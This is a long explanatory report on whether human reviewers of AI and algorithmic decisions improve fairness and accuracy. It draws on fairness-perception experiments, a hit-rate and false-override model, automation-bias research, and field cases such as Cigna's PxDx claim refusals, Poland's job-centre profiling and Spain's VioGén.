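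The differences are small, and all four arrangements scored above the midpoint of the scale. The fourth official comes close to rubber-stamping, and the researchers told participants so fairly plainly. Participants noticed, since they preferred the official who always did the analysis. But an official who seldom looked was enough to bring the rating back to that of an ordinary human process.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that perceived fairness depended even less on the human's effort. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. Adding the human closed the fairness gap even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. Chen and colleagues therefore warn of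 "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a badly flawed system look legitimate.

Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), the abstract of an earlier Tinbergen Institute talk on this work, reports that Black participants also had a smaller gap to begin with. Both differences may be because people who doubt that human judges treat them fairly see less to lose when AI replaces a judge and less to gain when a judge reviews the AI's decisions.

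| Experiment | What participants learned about the reviewer | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Supervises every decision | No significant gain over full automation |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Oversees the decision if the system's confidence is low | No detectable gain over full automation |
| Yurrita and colleagues, rentals | Evaluates the system's output and decides | About 1.25 points above full automation |
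| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Has the final say and always analyses the case | 0.56 points above full automation |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Has the final say but only sometimes analyses the case | 0.20 points above full automation |
| Chen and colleagues, courts | Has final authority, with thorough or minimal scrutiny | As fair as a human judge in both cases |

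Perceived fairness seems to depend more on the reviewer's formal authority than on what the reviewer does with it. A bank could exploit this by changing a reviewer's job description from "monitors the system" to "makes the final decision", even if the reviewer still approved the same refusals at the same speed. The evidence comes from a rough comparison of experiments that also differ in setting, wording and how they measured fairness. No experiment has tested this directly by changing only the reviewer's authority within one scenario.

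None of these vignettes specified how often the reviewer overrode the system or whether the overrides were right, so participants had to guess. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, they expected a human who always analysed the case alongside the algorithm to be the most accurate of the four arrangements, and this belief explained a good part of why they thought that arrangement fairer than a human alone. It didn't explain their dislike of full automation, which they thought less fair than a human even though they expected it to be about as accurate.

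### Appeals, hearings and reasons

Letting people contest an automated decision can also make it seem fairer, even when no person is in charge of it. In the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues told some participants that Kim could not challenge the refusal. They told others that Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would then reconsider the decision. They told a third group that Kim could have a different human make a new decision from the original information. Both options for contesting the refusal clearly raised perceived procedural fairness, and together they accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

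Participants' overall ratings of the two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly, even though one kind could go back to the machine that had just refused Kim. But they considered the appeal to a human more ethical. The gain from contestability arose partly because one of the seven questions asked whether Kim could appeal, and the answers to that question changed by far the most.

Participants thought Kim had little say even with a right to appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of voice rose from −1.84 with no appeal to −0.81 with the first kind of appeal and −0.65 with the second. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. People can evidently think an appeal makes a process fairer while doubting that the appeal will achieve anything.

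The robot-court experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested voice more directly by giving some of the people in court a hearing before the AI judge. Both the hearing and making the AI's decision easier to interpret narrowed the gap between human and AI judges. Lind, Kanfer and Earley had found that people value speaking to someone who has already decided, but in these experiments people valued a chance to speak to something that cannot respect anyone. The relational explanation can still account for this if the court shows respect by providing the hearing. However, the human judges' remaining advantage had more to do with participants' belief that a human would be accurate and thorough than with doubts about whether the AI had given people a good opportunity to speak.

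Giving reasons for a decision can have some of the same effect as involving a human. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), an experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, showed official letters to 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population. The letters concerned an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Half of the participants got letters signed by an official, and the other half got unsigned letters saying the decision was fully automated. The letters gave no reason, an empty reason ("applicable regulations"), a general rule, or one of two explanations of the individual case. The causal explanation named the fact behind the decision, and the counterfactual one described what would have changed the result, such as applying to daycare centres further from home.

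When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions nearly 0.6 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. A causal explanation of the individual case raised the rating of automated decisions by about 1.2 points and of human ones by about 0.8, which narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points. In the university and asylum scenarios, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach's estimates imply that people considered an automated decision with this explanation about 0.6 points fairer than a human decision without reasons.

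This experiment had no reviewer, but it shows that people need little evidence of human involvement to see a decision as fairer. The two sets of letters differed only in the signature and the sentence about automation, and a clerk who signed refusals without reading the files would produce the same letter as one who read them. Even an empty reason, citing only the "applicable regulations", raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. In the university scenario, an official who gave only that reason was rated about as fair as one who explained the individual case. Participants seem to have demanded more of the machine, which they rated much higher when it gave a real explanation than when it gave an empty one.

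### Willingness to use AI

People who use an AI system's recommendations can also be more willing to accept them when a human is involved, especially when they are that human. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on this in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

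Students who had to accept whatever estimate they received chose the model 66 per cent of the time, so they showed little aversion to algorithms. Those who could adjust the estimate before submitting it chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions.

Their confidence was misplaced, because the adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. Sele and Chugunova found no statistically significant loss of accuracy when they looked only at predictions based on the model's estimates. More worryingly, students changed estimates less often when the errors were large than when they were small, and when they did change a badly wrong estimate, they tended to change it by less. They also adjusted the model's estimates less often than the almost identical human ones, which is a sign of automation bias.

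In an earlier experiment, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who built the model that Sele and Chugunova used, found that people are much more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. How much they could modify them made little difference. People tend to lose faith in an algorithm quickly once they see it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a human, and being able to make small changes seems to make up for some of that lost faith.

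An organisation could take advantage of this by letting its staff make only small changes, which would gain most of the acceptance while limiting the harm from bad overrides. But the same limit would stop them from fixing large errors, however obvious. A loan officer who can move a credit score by two points may feel in control but be unable to help an electrician whose income the system misread.

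Sele and Chugunova's students could adjust the forecast themselves, as the officer can, whereas applicants would know only that someone else could. The students' 7-point increase is therefore weak evidence of how many applicants would accept the officer's decisions.

### Is it good to reassure people about a good system?

If an AI system makes better decisions than people do, but many people refuse to use it unless a human is involved, a reviewer who only reassures them might do good, because more people would get the better decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results give this argument some support. Their participants disliked full automation for reasons that had little to do with accuracy, so publishing the system's error rate might not persuade them to accept it.

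In *Human oversight of AI*, published in In-Mind, Markus Langer and colleagues dispute the value of such reassurance. They imagine one hospital that automatically uses treatment plans written by a tool called DocBot, and another where doctors review the plans first. Patients may trust the second hospital more because they assume that the doctor catches mistakes, can explain the plan, and can be persuaded to change it. That trust is unwarranted if the doctor can't do these things.

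Langer and colleagues also ask how a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time could tell which of DocBot's diagnoses are wrong if DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time. The same figures can illustrate how reassurance alone could increase the number of correct diagnoses. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 660 accept DocBot without a reviewer and the other 340 see a doctor who doesn't use it. On average, 866 patients would get a correct diagnosis. If adding a reviewer who changes none of DocBot's diagnoses raised acceptance to 730, the total would be 873. The acceptance rates come from Sele and Chugunova's students and are only illustrative here.

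Those seven extra correct diagnoses would be lost if the reviewer started overriding DocBot and lowered its accuracy from 90 to 89 per cent. Using a reviewer to reassure patients is easier to justify when more of them would otherwise refuse DocBot. If a reviewer raised acceptance from 300 patients to 800, the hospital would make more correct diagnoses overall as long as the reviewed diagnoses were right more than about 84 per cent of the time. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, greater acceptance would not have improved accuracy, because the human estimates were just as accurate as the model's.

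The argument also holds only if DocBot is more accurate than the doctors, but human review reassures patients either way. If DocBot were right only 70 per cent of the time, moving the same 70 patients to it would result in seven fewer correct diagnoses. Patients would feel just as comfortable, since the experiments suggest that even a cursory review is enough. They might also be less likely to seek a second opinion, which is one way a hospital could find out that DocBot was performing badly. So the hospital has to establish DocBot's accuracy before it reassures anyone, and it can't treat patients' trust as evidence that the system is accurate.

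Participants in the court and public-sector experiments knew that the human did little checking and still rated the process about as fair as a purely human one. A hospital with good evidence may therefore not have to exaggerate the doctor's role to get patients to accept DocBot. But the human in those experiments always had the final say, and patients might react quite differently on learning that the doctor had no power to change the plan.

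Langer and colleagues point out that people's attitudes may change as they become more familiar with AI, in which case the need for reassurance may fade. In the meantime, an accurate explanation of the individual case also makes an automated decision seem fairer, and it gives the patient a chance to spot mistakes, which a reviewer who explains nothing does not. For example, a patient who reads that DocBot chose a drug because she has no allergies can tell the hospital that she does.

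## How well do reviewers catch AI errors in experiments?

A reviewer who has the power to change an AI system's decisions can make them more accurate or less. Three numbers determine which: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong (the error rate, e), the reviewer's hit rate (h) and the reviewer's false-override rate (f). The reviewer fixes a share h × e of all cases and spoils a share f × (1 − e). If every case has two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, and all mistakes cost the same, review reduces errors only if

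h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a bank's system decides 10,000 applications and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the 500 errors but also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions. This fixes 250 decisions and spoils 190, reducing the number of errors from 500 to 440. The bank then buys a better system that gets only 2 per cent wrong. With the same rates as before, the reviewer now fixes 100 decisions and spoils 196, increasing the number of errors from 200 to 296.

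| System's error rate | Mistakes without review | Fixed by the reviewer | Spoiled by the reviewer | Mistakes with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

This reviewer adds more mistakes than they correct once the system's error rate drops below f ÷ (f + h), or about 3.8 per cent. The bank might never notice, because its total number of mistakes fell from 440 to 296 when it changed systems. It would have to count the mistakes the new system makes without review to discover that the reviewer raises the total by 96.

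The result changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the reviewer sees only refusals, and wrongly refusing someone does twice as much harm as wrongly lending to someone. Fixing 100 wrongful refusals then prevents as much harm as 200 bad loans would cause, so review prevents slightly more harm than it causes by producing 196 bad loans. Review helps less when a decision has more than two possible outcomes, because the reviewer may notice that a benefit payment is wrong and replace it with another wrong amount. Errors also vary in size, and the students described by Oxford Law Blogs left large errors uncorrected more often than small ones.

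Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes ten hours. Even a checker who never makes a mistake saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5 per cent.

### Why better systems are harder to review

When a system is nearly always right, a reviewer who disagrees with it is probably wrong. In the example, 57 per cent of the reviewer's overrides are correct with the older system, but only 34 per cent with the newer one.

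If a reviewer decides every case afresh and always prefers their own answer, the final decisions will be exactly as accurate as the reviewer. If the doctor in In-Mind's DocBot example did this, the share of wrong diagnoses would double from 10 to 20 per cent. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can help only by overriding it selectively, in cases where it is unusually likely to be wrong. This is hardest when the human and the machine find the same cases difficult. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) measures this overlap by the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is high, the doctor tends to be wrong about the same patients that DocBot misdiagnoses.

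Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's skill from their caution. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer overrides it. Telling reviewers to be more critical may change only their criterion, in which case they will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs.

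The theory's simplest model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width, shifted upwards, for wrong ones. Under that assumption, the bank's reviewer could raise the hit rate from 50 to 70 per cent only by letting the false-override rate rise from 2 to about 6.3 per cent. With the older system, the reviewer would then fix 350 mistakes and create about 600. A reviewer with the same skill who stepped in only when an output looked plainly wrong might have a hit rate of 30 per cent and a false-override rate of 0.5 per cent. Even with the newer system, that reviewer would fix 60 mistakes and create 49. So reviewers should override less as the system improves, which they can't do sensibly without knowing how accurate it is.

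Getting this balance wrong can greatly reduce performance when the machine is much better than the person. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models a person who receives yes-or-no advice from a machine. If the machine is, for example, three times as sensitive as the person, someone who trusts it too little does worse than the machine alone, and small changes in trust can have a large effect on performance. Pairs with similar sensitivity are not prone to this loss.

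The errors that remain in a better system can also be harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with face recognition software, which reports a match when two photographs score above a similarity threshold. The researchers collected pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms would report as matches at various thresholds. At the loosest threshold, the software wrongly matches about one in 1,000 pairs of different people. In the strictest range tested, it wrongly matches between one in a million and one in 100,000.

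The team then asked 801 volunteers without special training to judge 12 pairs each. The volunteers could detect false matches, but were less likely to detect those that occur at stricter thresholds. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided, so deference to it can't explain the difference, and these pairs were evidently harder for people as well. The volunteers' performance also varied with the algorithm that had produced the errors, although all four were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs in each range, so typical false matches may be easier to spot.

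### Reviewers against the machine alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

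The second comparison is stricter than necessary for judging corrective oversight, which only has to beat the AI system. It is more informative to separate the results by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), so human involvement was corrective. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, which is the situation where adding a human made the results worse on average.

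Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. To improve on the AI's 73 per cent by that much, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

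The meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, a sign that the problem was fading. But the newer studies in the same team's update look no better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

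The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Without that comparison, an experiment can't show whether oversight corrects the AI's errors, even if it shows that the AI helped its users. The update also combines accuracy with outcomes such as speed and creative quality, so it is less specific to review than the original. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

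### Overruling a system that is right

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that with very accurate systems, overruling correct advice is a greater danger than trusting faulty machines, which used to be researchers' main worry. The article draws on work by Rieger and colleagues (2025) about why highly reliable systems often lead to disappointing results. In one of its examples, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 80 per cent for an AI system, and radiologists who used the system did worse than the system alone.

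The article suggests that people who are legally and morally responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that approving every output doesn't feel like doing the job. They also tend to act as if a system were less reliable than it is, even after seeing its accuracy figures, and to dismiss advice from a machine that they would take from a person. A legal duty to oversee the system could strengthen the urge to step in.

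Gaube and colleagues trace the finding that reviewers add errors to an experiment on risk assessments by Green and Chen (2019), which showed that human involvement can introduce inaccuracy and bias. Many systems have become more accurate since then, so reviewers can now turn more correct decisions into wrong ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification on their own, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. However, answering first may have made participants reluctant to change their answers, and reviewers at work often see the system's answer before forming their own.

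### Following a system that is wrong

Automation bias, by contrast, leads to two kinds of error that both lower the hit rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when people miss a problem that the system did not flag. A loan officer commits the first by confirming a mistaken refusal, and the second by failing to open a file because the system raised no warning.

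Researchers at Ohio State University tested how far bad AI advice can mislead people with medical training. In *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care, rating their concern about each of ten cases from 0 to 10. All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and some also saw an AI prediction. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent, which presumably means that participants became more concerned about the wrong patients.

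*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, warns that average results in such evaluations can hide rare but severe failures. A hospital could find that its nurses do better with the AI across a hundred ordinary patients and still not know how they would perform when the AI was badly wrong.

Some automation bias comes from reluctance to do extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took more effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A bank that requires reviewers to write a justification for overriding the AI, but not for approving its decision, also makes correcting the AI take more effort than accepting its decision.

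Time pressure could make automation bias worse, or it could improve results by stopping people from interfering with a good system. Rieger and Manzey (2020) examined this by having people screen luggage X-rays under different time limits, with a highly reliable aid, an unreliable one or none. The evidence is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task and its context.

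The same reviewer can suffer from automation bias and also override too much. A reviewer with a hit rate of 20 per cent and a false-override rate of 5 per cent accepts most of the system's errors, yet would make a system with a 10 per cent error rate worse. Telling this reviewer to trust the system more would lead them to wrongly override fewer correct decisions but also to miss more errors, because it would not improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell errors from correct decisions.

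### Reviewing a system that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers can stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

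The applicants were real people, 528 Italian and German residents who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. Both groups could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

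About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers explained the difference and warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the professionals more sceptical. They followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. But this small influence still affected who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also turned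 choices against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Money may explain why they didn't resist the generic model. It predicted applicants' performance with about 91 to 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair model, so its advice was profitable even though it was discriminatory. The experiment therefore tested whether people would reject discriminatory advice at their own expense, which is harder than noticing a mistake. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A loan officer with a sales target may face a similar choice.

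An experiment reported by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, had a better result. Recruiters who worked with AI produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than lists from the AI alone or from recruiters alone. They looked through the recommended candidates before searching for more, and those who deliberated longer produced fairer lists. The Joint Research Centre's participants, by contrast, could only choose between two applicants they were given.

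### Following the advice one already agrees with

Reviewers may follow the system when its output fits their prejudices and override it when it doesn't, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. Selten and colleagues (2023) found that public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. When a biased recommendation matches a reviewer's prejudice, it can make that prejudice seem objective.

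Selective adherence makes a reviewer's hit rate differ between groups of people. If a system wrongly refuses 100 local applicants and 100 foreign ones, an officer who is suspicious of foreigners might correct 60 of the locals' refusals but only 20 of the foreigners'. The officer's overall hit rate of 40 per cent may seem acceptable, but 80 foreigners remain wrongly refused compared with 40 locals, even though the system had treated the two groups equally.

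The Joint Research Centre's results offer only weak support for selective adherence. Professionals who said they preferred a type of applicant chose that type more often, but the link was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no AI. The AI didn't reduce the effect of their prejudices, and it doesn't seem to have amplified it. Gaudeul and colleagues still describe participants as overriding the fair model to suit their own preferences and following the generic one more when it agreed with them. People would show that pattern even if they gave every recommendation the same small weight and otherwise chose whom they liked.

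### Do explanations help?

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that an AI output is wrong, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together. In their 2026 update, they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These gains may not mean that reviewers catch more errors, because people can also improve on their own performance by following a good system more often, including when it is wrong.

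*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. This showed them that the model gave higher grades for high incomes, but not whether it was right about a particular person. When the bank's system misread the electrician's irregular income, an explanation of "low income" would only have made the refusal look reasonable. A list of the monthly figures the system used would have let a loan officer compare them with her bank statements.

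A prominent AI recommendation can outweigh useful information. In the Ohio State University experiment, some participants saw notes on which of the patient's data mattered, including data that contradicted the AI's prediction. The notes had very little effect, and participants' concern followed the prediction, which appeared in a solid red bar.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 people decide whether to grant parole unaided, with AI recommendations, and with charts showing how biased the AI was, in an order that varied between participants. Overall accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three conditions. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points unaided, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts.

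However, participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and luck has more effect on a small number of decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Most of the apparent improvement is therefore about what chance would produce, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers were not a problem. The recommendations and charts were also simulated, with the AI right only half the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people review a system that works.

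Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance more dependably, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. But reviewers may then cling to their first answer, as participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* may have done. An organisation might find that risk more acceptable with a mediocre system than with an excellent one.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

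Review is easier in experiments than at work in one important respect, because experiments contain so many errors. The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27 per cent of the time, and in Edakoth and colleagues' study, three-quarters of the face pairs each volunteer judged showed different people. A reviewer at a bank may check fifty correct decisions for each wrong one, and has to keep checking all year rather than for ten minutes.

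The experiments are unfair to reviewers in other respects. Many participants have no training in the task. Edakoth and colleagues note that professional facial examiners compare unfamiliar faces more accurately than other people do, and that even telling beginners to focus on particular features can help, although the benefit depends on the training method. Participants also rarely have to answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but the effect could go in either direction. A loan officer who fears a complaint from an applicant has a reason to look harder, while one who fears having to justify an override to a manager has a reason to accept the AI's recommendation.

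Few reviewers find out whether they were right. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. But some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of hiring, where a reviewer may have to protect applicants from unfairness without knowing whose interpretation of fairness applies. In such cases, an experimenter has to choose an interpretation before counting errors.

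Perhaps the greatest omission from these experiments is information that the AI system lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models the same facts about applicants that the professionals saw. This kept the comparison clean but removed the best reason to expect a less accurate human to improve on a machine. The professionals thought their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation. A loan officer who can phone the electrician and read her bank statements has information the system doesn't. If that raised the officer's hit rate to 80 per cent and cut the false-override rate to 0.5 per cent, the officer would fix 160 of the better system's 200 mistakes and overturn only 49 of its correct decisions.

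## When do reviewers at work rubber-stamp, and when do they correct?

Being able to request an applicant's bank statements helps a loan officer only if there is time to read them, and reviewers' jobs differ greatly in how much time they allow. Some reviewers approve almost everything, so their organisation makes the same errors its system would have made alone. In one American study, bail judges often overrode an algorithm, and most of them made things worse. But staff at two American child protection agencies seem to have noticed things the software missed.

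### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, employs doctors as "medical directors" to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. For some cheap tests and treatments, Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of accepted reasons for the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director.

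An investigation by two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, found that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal records, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one described getting through 50 in ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

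Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) presented PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna puts the number of procedures at about 50 and says it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims. It says medical directors review the rest and have no incentive to refuse them. Cigna gives no figure of its own for how long a review takes, and the 94 per cent is irrelevant here because the doctors' job is to check the other 6 per cent.

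Cigna also objects to the word "algorithm", most recently in a court filing (Cigna, 2025), and says the software merely matches codes. PxDx is much simpler than the AI systems that banks and hospitals now buy, but a simple rule can also give a wrong answer, and a doctor can approve it without checking. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency, and paid only after an independent reviewer found on appeal that the test had been necessary. The records that ProPublica saw show how fast the doctors worked, but not how many of their refusals were wrong.

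The speed was part of the business case. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. PxDx made refusals cheap because nobody had to open a file. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was about $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The former executive who led the development of PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient".

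Patients have sued Cigna. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, he had to take most of the patients' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also removed three of the six patients from the claims about PxDx, because Cigna had produced unrebutted evidence that it had not used PxDx on their bills. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still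 questioning witnesses in August 2026, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

### Clerks who kept the computer's answer

The reason for rubber-stamping was less obvious in Poland's job centres, which weren't trying to save the cost of a doctor. From 2014 to 2019, they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help a person could apply for. About 30 per cent were put in the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, the centres could offer them very little.

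Clerks at Polish job centres could reject the computer's choice of profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that they did so in just under one in 100 cases. They were usually too busy to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They deferred to the system even though 44 per cent of local job centres told the government it was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

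A very accurate system would need few overrides, but this one probably needed more than it got. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third profile. But nobody seems to have measured how many individual profiles were wrong, and it's not obvious what a correct profile would have been.

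The 1 per cent also understates the clerks' influence, because they fed the system much of its information. They interviewed each person and matched the answers to options on set lists, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, this required many discretionary judgements that no legal rule guided. A clerk who understood the scoring could presumably change a person's profile by choosing a different option, and this would not appear in the statistics as an override.

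Job centres also used the same software very differently. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The law and the software were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the offices or the clerks. AlgorithmWatch mentions local organisational culture, which is plausible but vague.

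Spanish police also seldom change the risk level set by their software, VioGén. When a woman reports domestic violence, officers fill in a questionnaire, and VioGén estimates the risk that she will be attacked again. The risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level, but they kept the one VioGén gave in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2022 report by the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms.

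That figure has become a standard example of automation bias, but it can't by itself show whether the officers followed the system blindly. If VioGén underestimated the danger for one woman in 20, officers would keep its answer 95 per cent of the time whether they corrected every such case or raised the level for one woman in 20 at random. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong.

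### A fault that exposed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been.

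Staff overrode a larger share of wrong scores than of correct ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. That alone doesn't prove that they reduced the total number of errors.

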